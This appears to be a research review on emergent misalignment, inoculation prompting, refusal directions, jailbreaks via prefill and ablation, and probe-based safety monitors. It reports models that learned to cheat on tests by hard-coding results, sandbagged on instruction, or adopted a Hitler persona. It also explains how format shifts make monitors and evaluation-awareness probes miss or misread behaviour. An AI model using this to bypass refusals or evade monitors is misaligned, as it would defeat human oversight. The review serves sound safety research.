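The topic of a question can have the same effect as its format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

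Further training on good behaviour worked better than mixing. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, GPT-4o's rate with the coding prompt was 0.41%, about ten times its rate without the prompt. The remaining effect was small, since 0.41% is only about ten answers in 2,400.

The effect is larger in a more realistic setting. According to Dubiński and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic gave safety training in a chat format to models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The models' misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where they acted as agents.

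*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) compared the effects of changing the task, such as tutoring or critique, and changing the subject area between training and testing. Misalignment usually spread most strongly when the test task matched the training task, and changing the subject made less difference. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reformatted bad medical advice, unusual artistic preferences and insecure code without changing their content, and found that format alone could greatly alter how much misalignment the training caused.

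Even aligned training data can have a local effect of this kind. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), four models became more misaligned in the subject area of the aligned examples they had trained on. On privacy questions, Llama 3.2 3B's misalignment rate was 31.2% after training on privacy examples and 13% after training on safety examples. A general alignment test could easily miss this.

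*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implies, and that minor properties of the training data can determine whether it appears or can be reversed. Some of the measured misalignment may therefore come from the datasets and the choice of test, which is a good reason not to apply any of the percentages above to another model. But differences in training data can't explain the effect of format that Dubiński and colleagues measured, because they asked the same trained models the same questions with and without the coding prompt.

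### Inoculation prompting

Some researchers deliberately use different instructions in training and testing. Inoculation prompting is used when the training data contain an unwanted behaviour. The developer fine-tunes the model with an added instruction asking for that behaviour, then removes the instruction before release. PTST instead leaves the training prompt alone and adds an instruction against bad behaviour after fine-tuning.

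Two groups introduced the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first demonstrated it on a harmless example. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers in capitalised Spanish, with a system prompt saying the model always speaks Spanish. Without the prompt, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

Tan and colleagues then applied the technique to emergent misalignment. Adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training on three datasets, including one of insecure code, greatly reduced later misalignment. The model trained on insecure code still wrote it, because the prompt targeted the wider misbehaviour. They propose that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

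Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on cheating in code, flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In the coding experiment, every training answer passed the one visible test by hard-coding its result. The inoculation prompts asked for this behavior, for example "Your code should only work on the provided test case". When tested without such a prompt, the inoculated models cheated less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained on the same data with a neutral prompt.

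All four inoculation prompts in this experiment also worked better than PTST. But the experiment used the base version of Qwen 2 7B, which had little safety training for PTST to preserve, and it put the safety instruction in the user's message, while Lyu and colleagues had put it in the system prompt. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how well PTST keeps an already safe model safe, which was its original purpose.

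The method also depends heavily on wording. In the flattery experiment, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way. Prompts that drew more of the bad behaviour from the model before fine-tuning usually inoculated better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. A developer also has to know what the bad behaviour is. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the prompts often fail to elicit it, possibly because the model refuses.

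A model that stops flattering users must also correct their mistakes. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that inoculated models rarely did so on a rebuilt version of the mathematics test used to measure flattery.

### Whether a different prompt is enough

Inoculation's benefit might have little to do with what the prompt means. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) shows that a fixed but arbitrary training prompt can also stop a learned behaviour from appearing when the prompt is absent, because the model learns to behave that way only when the prompt is present. This can suppress wanted behaviour too, and consistent formatting tokens can have the same effect as a repeated sentence. Riché and Warncke could not determine how much of inoculation's benefit this explains, because the amount varied with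 the set-up. Rephrasing the prompt across examples sometimes restored the wanted behaviour, but it often restored the unwanted behaviour too.

Both original papers tested irrelevant prompts. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions not to write in C#, for example, worked much worse than asking the model to cheat. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt closely resembling a working one, but with no mention of flawed code, did not reduce misalignment. Merely using a different prompt was therefore not enough in those experiments, although it may have contributed.

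*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, another ICML 2026 paper, adds evidence that the prompt's meaning matters. In three 6.9-billion-parameter models, a strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and instructions to show the bad trait worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the test included the inoculation prompt. If the models had only learned to misbehave when the prompt was present, restoring it should have removed all the protection.

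In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, restoring the prompt did bring the behaviour back. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples, and used an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character in role-play. They then asked for the model's name in the format of the 90 examples. Models trained without inoculation identified as Hitler in 31% of answers. Seven of the ten inoculated models did so in at most 1% of answers without a system prompt, but the rate was close to 100% with the inoculation prompt.

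Some unrelated prompts that shared a few words with the inoculation prompt also acted as triggers, as did an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers, so the problem varies a good deal with the wording.

Similarly, models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt gave misaligned answers when a system prompt merely told them to be truth-seeking or honest. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not. An operator could easily write such a system prompt without expecting any harm.

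These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, often on answers written by another model. Anthropic's researchers used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic began using it to train Claude. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* notes that general prompts worked well in reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning needed prompts that described the specific misbehaviour.

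Dubiński and colleagues approximated two features of that setting. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they tested it with the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers to the eight open-ended questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data also lowered the rate with the training prompt, to 3.1% from 6.3% when the reasoning had been removed.

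Newer methods aim to limit the triggers by changing the training prompts. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculation prompt only to examples that contain the unwanted behaviour. The clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements, or sentences that negate the inoculation prompt, so that training also pairs similar wording with good behaviour.

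## Measurements inside the model: where refusal is decided

Fine-tuning experiments show that a model can refuse reliably in one template and much less reliably in another, but they don't show how the template's tokens affect the decision to refuse. Researchers have studied this by measuring and editing activations.

### Why the tokens after the request matter

Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, only moves it forwards, so the only template tokens that can hold information about a request are those that come after it, called post-instruction tokens. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last of these tokens.

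During safety training, the model learns to start a refusal just after the same few tokens each time, so it could easily come to depend on them.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, started by observing that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the post-instruction tokens are missing. In Llama 2, these tokens are only the closing instruction mark. Because information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, removing the mark leaves every activation on the request unchanged, including anything the model had computed there about harmfulness. The lost refusals must therefore depend on what normally happens after the request. This argument doesn't extend to removing the whole template, because that also changes the tokens before the request.

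### The refusal direction

Much of this research builds on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At every layer and every post-instruction token, they averaged the activations h for each group and took the difference:

r = mean(h for harmful instructions) − mean(h for harmless instructions)

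This vector is a direction in activation space that points from the typical harmless case to the typical harmful one. For each model, Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate vector that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

They then intervened in two ways. Ablation removes the part of each activation that lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (u · h)u

where u is r scaled to length one. Addition instead sets h′ = h + r at a single layer. Under ablation, the models largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful requests. Under addition, they refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

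The direction controls refusal in these models, but the experiment doesn't show that refusal is decided at the post-instruction tokens. Arditi and colleagues looked for candidate directions only at those tokens, and they applied both interventions at every token.

The effect of ablation also varied with the system prompt. When Arditi and colleagues built the ablation into the weights of Llama 2 7B, the attack success rate (ASR) on 159 HarmBench requests was 22.6% with the default system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, the rates were 79.2% and 74.8%. Llama 2's default prompt contains safety rules and Qwen's does not, but further tests suggested that the wording alone does not explain the difference. The same intervention may therefore have very different effects with different rendered prompts.

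### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction found by comparing the two groups could represent either harm or refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by studying the exceptions, harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared activations at two positions, the last token of the request and the last post-instruction token.

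The model's activations grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the request and by the model's decision at the last post-instruction token, where the template ends. Activations for accepted harmful requests, for example, resembled those for other harmful requests at the first position and those for accepted harmless requests at the second. Refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal strong.

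Zhao and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not show that the two had different effects.

Zhao and colleagues designed a reply-inversion test. They added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that considers the request harmful should therefore give the agreeable-sounding answer. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, the model normally answered "Certainly",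 but either reversing the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

A commenter on a LessWrong post about the paper, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, questioned whether "No" counts as a refusal here, since a model that replies "No" has answered the question rather than declined to answer it. The researchers replied that they had measured the rate of "No" answers, and that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by producing words associated with refusal.

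The objection matters most for the harmful requests. Adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No", which literally means the request is harmless. The direction may just make negative words more likely, or it may have changed the model's judgement. Asking for "A" or "B" instead would help show which. The evidence for the harmfulness direction is stronger because adding it made the model answer "Certainly", the opposite of a typical refusal.

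Later work also treats the signals as separable. *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes models to link the two directions in both the prompt and the response, so that a jailbreak cannot easily suppress refusal alone.

### Tracing refusal to the template

Leong and colleagues tested more directly whether refusal depends on the template. They studied six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama and Mistral families. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones with the same number of tokens, and compared the request and the post-instruction tokens as two regions of the prompt.

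First, they measured attention. Each layer has several attention heads, which take information from earlier tokens separately. For each head, they added up the attention that the last prompt token paid to each region and calculated

shift = attention for harmful requests − attention for harmless requests

In all six models, many attention heads shifted focus from the request to the template when the request was harmful. One head in Llama 3 8B focused on the word "tea" in a harmless request, but on the role label "assistant" in a harmful one.

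Leong and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether the information affects the decision, since more attention doesn't prove that it does. While a model processed a harmful request, they replaced some of the information its attention heads read with the corresponding information from a harmless request. They patched the template region and the request separately, and used a linear probe at the end of the prompt to estimate whether the model would comply. Patching the template region in a few important heads moved the estimate strongly towards compliance. Patching the request had much less effect, and in most models the gap remained as they patched more heads.

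Nothing in the post-instruction tokens themselves distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one, so that information must come from the request. The experiment suggests that the model then decides whether to refuse mainly from the information carried at those tokens, rather than directly from the request.

The probe only estimates what the model is about to do, so Leong and colleagues also patched the template region while the models wrote full answers to HarmBench requests. With the patch, the models complied about as often as under specialised jailbreaks, or more often, although the requests were unchanged. In Llama 3 8B, successful jailbreaks weakened the harmfulness signal at all the template positions the researchers examined. In failed attacks, the signal weakened at first but recovered in the middle layers.

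Finally, they tried applying the harmfulness signal beyond the template. A probe taken from the template region checked the activations as the model wrote its answer. When its reading passed a threshold, the program added the harmfulness direction to the activations to trigger a refusal. The table shows the ASR in percent for three kinds of jailbreak. AIM is a handwritten prompt, AmpleGCG generates suffixes, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request.

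| Model and attack | Original model | Signal also applied during the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, AIM | 89.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AmpleGCG | 62.3 | 5.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, PAIR | 94.3 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, AIM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, AmpleGCG | 29.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, PAIR | 56.6 | 16.2 |

Much of the weakness therefore seems to come from the model checking for harm too early and not checking again. The table covers only attacks, so it doesn't show how often the correction would interrupt harmless answers. Leong and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and don't assume that every safety-trained model relies on its template in this way.

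### The first tokens of the answer

Their results fit a 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training changes a model's behaviour mostly in the first few tokens of its answer, which researchers call shallow alignment. If refusal is decided at the end of the template and carried out in the first words of the answer, an attacker who supplies those words can bypass the decision. This would explain why prefill works so well on models that otherwise refuse nearly all harmful requests.

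Qi and colleagues proposed training models to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested a version of Gemma 2 9B trained this way. With harmful prefills of 500 tokens, it refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the test set, while the original refused at most 1.3%. Refusals became less frequent as the prefill grew longer.

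Zhang and colleagues then used the template as a defence. At intervals during an answer, they inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn and let the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contained a refusal, the program stopped the answer. For most well-aligned models, this restored refusal rates to above 95% at every prefill length tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from 2025, had refused less than 25% of requests after a 100-token prefill. With the defence, it refused more than 95% even after a 500-token prefill.

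Probes also detected harmfulness much more clearly at the inserted tokens than at the last token of the answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the inserted tokens collect evidence of harm from everything before them. However, the insertion also marks the start of a new turn, so the model may refuse partly because it no longer has to continue a sentence it has already started. The probe readings support the first explanation, while the restored refusals are consistent with both.

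### Newer models and written reasoning

The most extensive recent measurements are in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026), which compares 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, to their chat-trained versions. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which transforms the information at a single token.

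To measure support for refusal, they converted activations into scores z for possible next words and calculated

S = log Σ exp(z for refusal words) − log Σ exp(z for compliance words)

They compared how much each part of each layer changed S on harmful and harmless prompts. Probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and chat training did not systematically make it easier to detect. But in all 18 pairs, chat training made the feed-forward parts raise S more on harmful prompts. In the median model, the last quarter of the layers supplied 23% of this increase in S before chat training and 64% after.

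Weng and colleagues' comparison also has a template mismatch. They gave the chat models their templates and measured at the start of the answer, but measured the base models at the last input token, so some of the difference could come from the template. When they used the same input and position for six pairs of base and chat models, chat training still strengthened the refusal signal in all six, although the signal's distribution across layers varied.

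In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models that can write out their reasoning, the refusal signal stayed weak at the points measured during the reasoning and rose sharply just before the answer. With reasoning turned off, the signal was almost as strong at the start of the answer (a median of 13.9, compared with 16.8 with reasoning on). Refusal therefore appears at the boundary before the visible answer. With reasoning on, the reasoning separates that boundary from the user's request.

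The score measures whether the model is about to write a refusal word, which it normally isn't in the middle of its reasoning. The score therefore doesn't show that the model makes its decision at the boundary. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) finds that the written reasoning influences whether the model refuses. For requests whose outcome varied, the experiment kept the reasoning up to a given sentence and had the model write the rest ten times, to find which sentences settle the outcome. For these requests, the model can't have made its final decision at the template tokens after the request.

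The tokens that end the reasoning may still alter the decision. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and tracked its score throughout the reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, including small versions of DeepSeek-R1, the score stayed high during the reasoning and fell sharply at the template tokens that close it. In Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which refused more reliably, the score fell little or not at all. Switching off 3% of the attention heads in poorly aligned models lowered the attack success rate to below 10%, so those heads contributed to the failure.

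Yin and colleagues found a strong refusal signal during the reasoning and Weng and colleagues found a weak one, but they measured different things. Yin and colleagues used a probe, which can detect that a model will probably refuse later, while Weng and colleagues used a score that detects refusal words about to appear. Yin and colleagues also trained their probe on the final tokens of ordinary conversations, so its readings in the middle of reasoning are less certain than the change in behaviour.

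A multiple-choice format can prevent the refusal signal from building up. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tracked models' likely next word from layer to layer on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from the WMDP benchmark. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, support for a refusal grew gradually when the question was open-ended. When the question was multiple-choice, the models instead moved abruptly towards the correct letter in the middle layers. This happened in all three subjects, although their refusal rates for open-ended questions differed greatly. A test that asks for a letter may therefore reveal little about whether a product would refuse the same question in conversation.

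### Self-descriptions

The template also affects what models say about themselves. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight open chat models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, ten questions about themselves, such as what it feels like to be them. Each model answered every question ten times with its template and ten times without. A Claude model judged whether each answer contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just an AI", or a claim to feelings or experiences.

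Removing the chat template lowered the share of answers containing a disclaimer from 53% to 36% and raised the share containing a claim to experience from 1% to 15%. All eight models changed in the same direction. The base versions had rates of 12% and 5.5%, so chat training affected self-descriptions even without the template.

For three models, Maczan computed a disclaimer direction by subtracting the average activation without a disclaimer from the average with one. He then added it to the models' activations as they answered without a template. The table gives the percentage of answers with a disclaimer.

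| Model | No template | No template, direction added | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 50 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 53 | 52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52 | 75 | 75 |

The close match for Llama and Gemma suggests, but doesn't prove, that the template works by adding this direction. Adding the direction also raised the rates when the template was present, so it promotes disclaimers in general. Any direction that promotes disclaimers could match the template's rate at some strength. The control was also unreliable for Qwen, where a random direction of the same size lowered the rate by 25 points, though it had little effect in Llama and Gemma.

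The disclaimer direction doesn't reproduce everything the template does, either. Removing that direction mostly left claims to experience unchanged, and the direction for those claims was only weakly related to it, so the template apparently changes at least two things. It may also help put the model in its usual role, since *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links models' default assistant character to its own direction.

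Maczan did not count refusals, but refusals and self-descriptions can share wording. Qwen3 8B often begins a refusal with "As a language model", according to *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. A judge that searches for such phrases could therefore mistake a change in self-description for a change in refusal.

### From edited activations to ordinary mismatches

Activation patching gives a model a combination of activations that no real prompt would produce, such as a harmful request followed by template tokens that carry information from a harmless one. The results show that disrupting the activations at the post-instruction tokens can stop a model from refusing. An ordinary template mismatch, such as a misplaced newline or a missing system prompt, is less targeted and may not disrupt them in the same way.

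The borrowed-template experiments suggest that replacing a model's template with another often doesn't stop it from refusing. Llama 3 8B kept refusing almost every request in formats whose markers it received as ordinary text. Those formats still put some tokens between the request and the answer, and the model may have used them as it uses the tokens of its own template. Removing the template leaves no such tokens, so the internal measurements explain the effect of removing a template better than the effect of replacing it.

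In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the link, using reasoning models. They compared the share of harmful requests that got a safe answer with and without the template, before and after additional safety training. Their own method adds a training condition in which the model can't attend to the template tokens but must still give the safe answer, along with harmless requests that contain alarming words. The table shows how many percentage points the safe-answer rate fell without the template, averaged over three test sets. The two DeepSeek-R1 models are smaller Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

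| Training | DeepSeek-R1 7B | DeepSeek-R1 14B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional safety training | 1.2 | −1.3 | 13.8 |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers | 12.8 | 7.6 | 15.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.5 | 11.7 | 13.5 |
| Liu and colleagues' method, fine-tuning | 3.6 | 4.0 | 12.9 |
| Liu and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning | 3.6 | 3.7 | 5.4 |

The two DeepSeek models became more dependent on the template as they became safer. On one test set, fine-tuning raised the 7B model's share of safe answers from 35% to 99% with the template and from 35% to 78% without it, so the training still helped when the template was missing. The model had little safety to lose before fine-tuning, and its safety then improved more in the format used for training.

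Blocking attention to the template was the part of the method that reduced this dependence. When Liu and colleagues left it out of fine-tuning for the 7B model, the loss without the template rose from 3.6 to 14.4 points. This links reliance on template tokens to an actual mismatch, but blocking attention also trains the model to refuse without a template, and that training alone might account for the improvement.

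A more direct test would use a mismatch that occurs in practice, such as a wrong delimiter or a dropped system prompt, and measure refusals and activations on the same requests. If the refusal signal weakened at the post-instruction tokens, the researcher could restore it there and see whether the refusals returned. Maczan's experiment does something similar for disclaimers, but none of these studies tests refusals this way under an accidental mismatch.

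## How probe readings change with format

Much of the evidence about where refusals originate in models comes from probes. Companies also use probes to monitor for misuse, because probes reuse activations that the model computes anyway and so add little computation (Khatri, *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, 2026). A monitor turns each reading into a yes or no, and a change of format can make that answer wrong even if the model handles the request normally.

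### From activation to alarm

To build a monitor, developers first fit a linear probe to labelled prompts, for example harmful and harmless ones. They may take the activation h at a single token, such as the last one before the answer, or average it over many tokens. The probe's score

s = w·h + c

tends to be high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. Last, they set a threshold T, often at the value that only 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts reach. The monitor raises an alarm whenever s is at least T.

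A format change can disrupt each of these steps. If the harmful training prompts have a different layout from the harmless ones, the probe may detect layout instead of harm.

If a probe's reading position is counted back from the end of the prompt, changing the template can also change which kind of token it reads. In the templates listed by *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), the third token from the end is a start-of-turn marker for Qwen2.5, the assistant label for DeepSeek-R1 and an end-of-turn marker for gpt-oss. Different positions can encode different properties, such as harmfulness and refusal, so *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends tying the position to the template instead of counting back from the end.

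The threshold can fail even when the probe still works. Suppose a new format adds the same vector d to every activation. Every score then changes by the same amount:

w·(h + d) + c = s + w·d

In an invented example, w = (1, 2) and d = (0.6, 0.2), so w·d = 1. In the old format, scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts. The table shows what happens if the new format raises or lowers every score by 1.

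| | Old format | Scores up by 1 | Scores down by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts flagged | 1% | 9% | 0.04% |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 75% | 95% | 37% |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

AUROC, the usual measure of a probe's quality, is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the prompts, so shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change it. A researcher who reports only AUROC would therefore see no change, even though the operator gets nine times as many false alarms or misses most of the harmful requests.

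If d is at right angles to w, then w·d = 0 and no score changes, however large d is. The size of the change in the activations is therefore a poor predictor of how much it harms the probe's readings.

### Tests that change the chat template

Few researchers have changed only the chat template and then measured a probe's readings. Ye and colleagues did, and their role probes gave nearly the same readings after the role labels were removed or replaced. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) also ran such an experiment in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. Neither group measured how often a probe for harmful requests raises false alarms at a fixed threshold, which the operator of a safety monitor would need to know.

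von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer factual questions, both as themselves and as a persona such as a flat-earther. A good lie detector should score the true answers above the false ones. They started from a probe that earlier researchers had trained on bare factual statements, then changed the reading position and the format of the training data one at a time. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. In the last column, true and false answers both follow the persona's system prompt, so the system prompt doesn't reveal which is which.

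| Training format and reading position | Own system prompts | Same persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No chat template, last token of the statement | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| No chat template, end-of-turn token | 0.900 | 0.898 |
| Chat template, end-of-turn token | 0.899 | 0.885 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from moving the reading position to the end-of-turn token. Putting the training statements into a chat added nothing on this test. But that token is part of the chat template, so the probe became much better once it used a token that chats also contain.

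The result did not carry over to Google's Gemma models, where von Klinski and colleagues compared only the original probe with the fully adapted one. When each answer had its own system prompt, the adapted probe scored lower than the original on Gemma 3 27B (0.735 against 0.840) and slightly higher on Gemma 4 31B (0.672 against 0.625). Under the same persona prompt, the adapted probe scored 0.215 on Gemma 4, so it usually ranked the false answer higher. Training a probe in the chat format evidently does not guarantee that it will work in that format.

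A product's template can also change when the operator installs a new version of the model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes for harmful prompts on one version and applied them to the next, without changing the probes' weights or threshold. In three of their nine updates to models in chat format, the rendered prompt changed too. Llama 3.1 added a default system block, Qwen2.5 changed the default system text, and OLMo 2 went from bare text to a chat template with its first round of chat training.

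After these updates, the probes flagged XSTest's safe questions 5.2, 2.4 and 10.4 times as often as before. After the six updates that kept the same format, the ratio ranged from 0.27 to 2.2. This suggests that format contributed, but the weights changed too, and Shire and Kim did not separate the two effects. On a broader set of harmless prompts, the Qwen update made almost no difference (a ratio of 1.03). Running the new Llama and Qwen models with the old system text would show how much of the change came from the format.

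### Probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, safety evaluations will overstate how safe it is in a product. Asking the model whether it is being tested suggests to it that it is, so researchers use probes instead.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained several probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the one they chose on pairs of examples that contained the same question about whether the model was being evaluated, with the answer "yes" in one example and "no" in the other. They subtracted the average activation for "no" from the average for "yes" and used the result as the probe's weights. The probe distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts in a separate dataset with an AUROC of 0.816, compared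 with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for a random direction.

Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four sets of prompts for testing deception. It classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each set as tests. They take this as a sign that such evaluations look artificial to models.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, questions this kind of evidence. Test questions usually have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, while users write freely. A probe trained only on tests in one layout and everyday prompts in another can separate them by layout alone.

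To check this, Devbunova collected test prompts and user prompts in both benchmark and free-form layouts. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user prompts as benchmark items, and the opening lines of dialogues from the MuTual dataset stood in for free-form tests. Devbunova trained a standard probe on Llama 3.1 8B using only ordinary benchmark questions and user prompts. A paired probe was trained on all four groups, so layout no longer predicted the label. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation".

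| Prompts | Layout | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | benchmark | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from MuTual | free | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User prompts | free | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark items | benchmark | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe followed the layout almost perfectly. Length does not explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training groups. Formal language does not explain it either, since rewriting users' prompts in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect. The first rewrites accidentally included answers, which partly hid the problem. The probe classified 55% to 70% of those rewrites as "evaluation", and 94% to 95% after the answers were removed.

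The evidence that paired training solves the problem is weaker. Devbunova tested the paired probe on held-out prompts from the same four groups used in training, so the probe may have learned to recognise the datasets, for instance by DeepSeek-V3's style of rewriting. Its perfect score on MuTual is suspicious because the opening line of a dialogue contains little to mark it as a test. Testing the probe on prompts from new sources would show whether it had only learned to recognise the datasets.

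The criticism also doesn't directly refute the 2025 result. Nguyen and colleagues trained their chosen probe on pairs with identical layouts, so it could not have learned to tell the two sides of a pair apart by layout. It may instead have learned something about answering yes, which is a separate objection. The two studies used different models as well.

However, some of the 2025 evidence points to layout. Prompts that the probe classified as tests often had more structure, and it misclassified real users' mathematics questions that resembled benchmark items. A count of special characters is too crude a baseline to rule this out. The threshold came from one dataset and was applied unchanged to the others, so the percentages for the deception tests could partly reflect a shift in scores. Applying the 2025 probe to the rewritten user prompts would be a simple check.

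There is also little sign that the probe's direction affects behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues told the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding the probe's direction to the activations recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. Later work has examined the format problem. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), for example, adds controls for format artefacts.

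All of this concerns the layout of the question, not the chat template. But templates could easily cause the same problem if a testing program sends benchmark questions as bare text and the researcher takes the everyday prompts from a product that applies a template.

### Training on matched formats

The same idea has had partial success against prompt injection. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes probes trained on attacks and harmless look-alikes in the same layout. When the researchers tested look-alikes in layouts that had appeared only in attacks during training, a classifier trained on standard data raised false alarms on a median of 92% in familiar applications and 69% in new ones. Training with look-alikes lowered these rates to 49% and 21%, compared with 11% and 10% for test examples in the layout of the training look-alikes.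 Because the improvement shrinks outside the formats that the training data cover, the researchers suggest adding look-alikes in every format.

It is still unclear whether a probe can detect prefill attacks in formats missing from its training data. Mitra (2026) tested this in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, but added a note in November 2026 that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported. Mitra also makes a theoretical argument that doesn't depend on those results. If a defence intervenes only when an activation looks unlike harmless ones, it will miss attacks that make the activation look harmless.

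### System prompts and deception probes

Many deception probes depend on system prompts for their training data. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, put the same factual statement after a system prompt with an instruction to be honest and after one with an instruction to deceive, then trained each probe to tell the two cases apart. The two cases differ only in the system prompt.

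Across 2,000 such probes trained on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of the pair of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. The layer explained 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the choice of tokens the probe used 0.6%, even though one option used only the template's tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the system prompts explained 71.0%.

These percentages depend on which options were tested. Natarajan and colleagues compared only three layers on Gemma, and the layer might have had a larger share if they had tested a wider range. Token choice had a small effect in their study, while reading position had a large effect on Llama 3.3 in the lie-detector experiment. These results may not conflict, because Natarajan and colleagues averaged over several tokens of an answer in chat format, while the weak probe in the lie-detector experiment came from bare statements and a single token.

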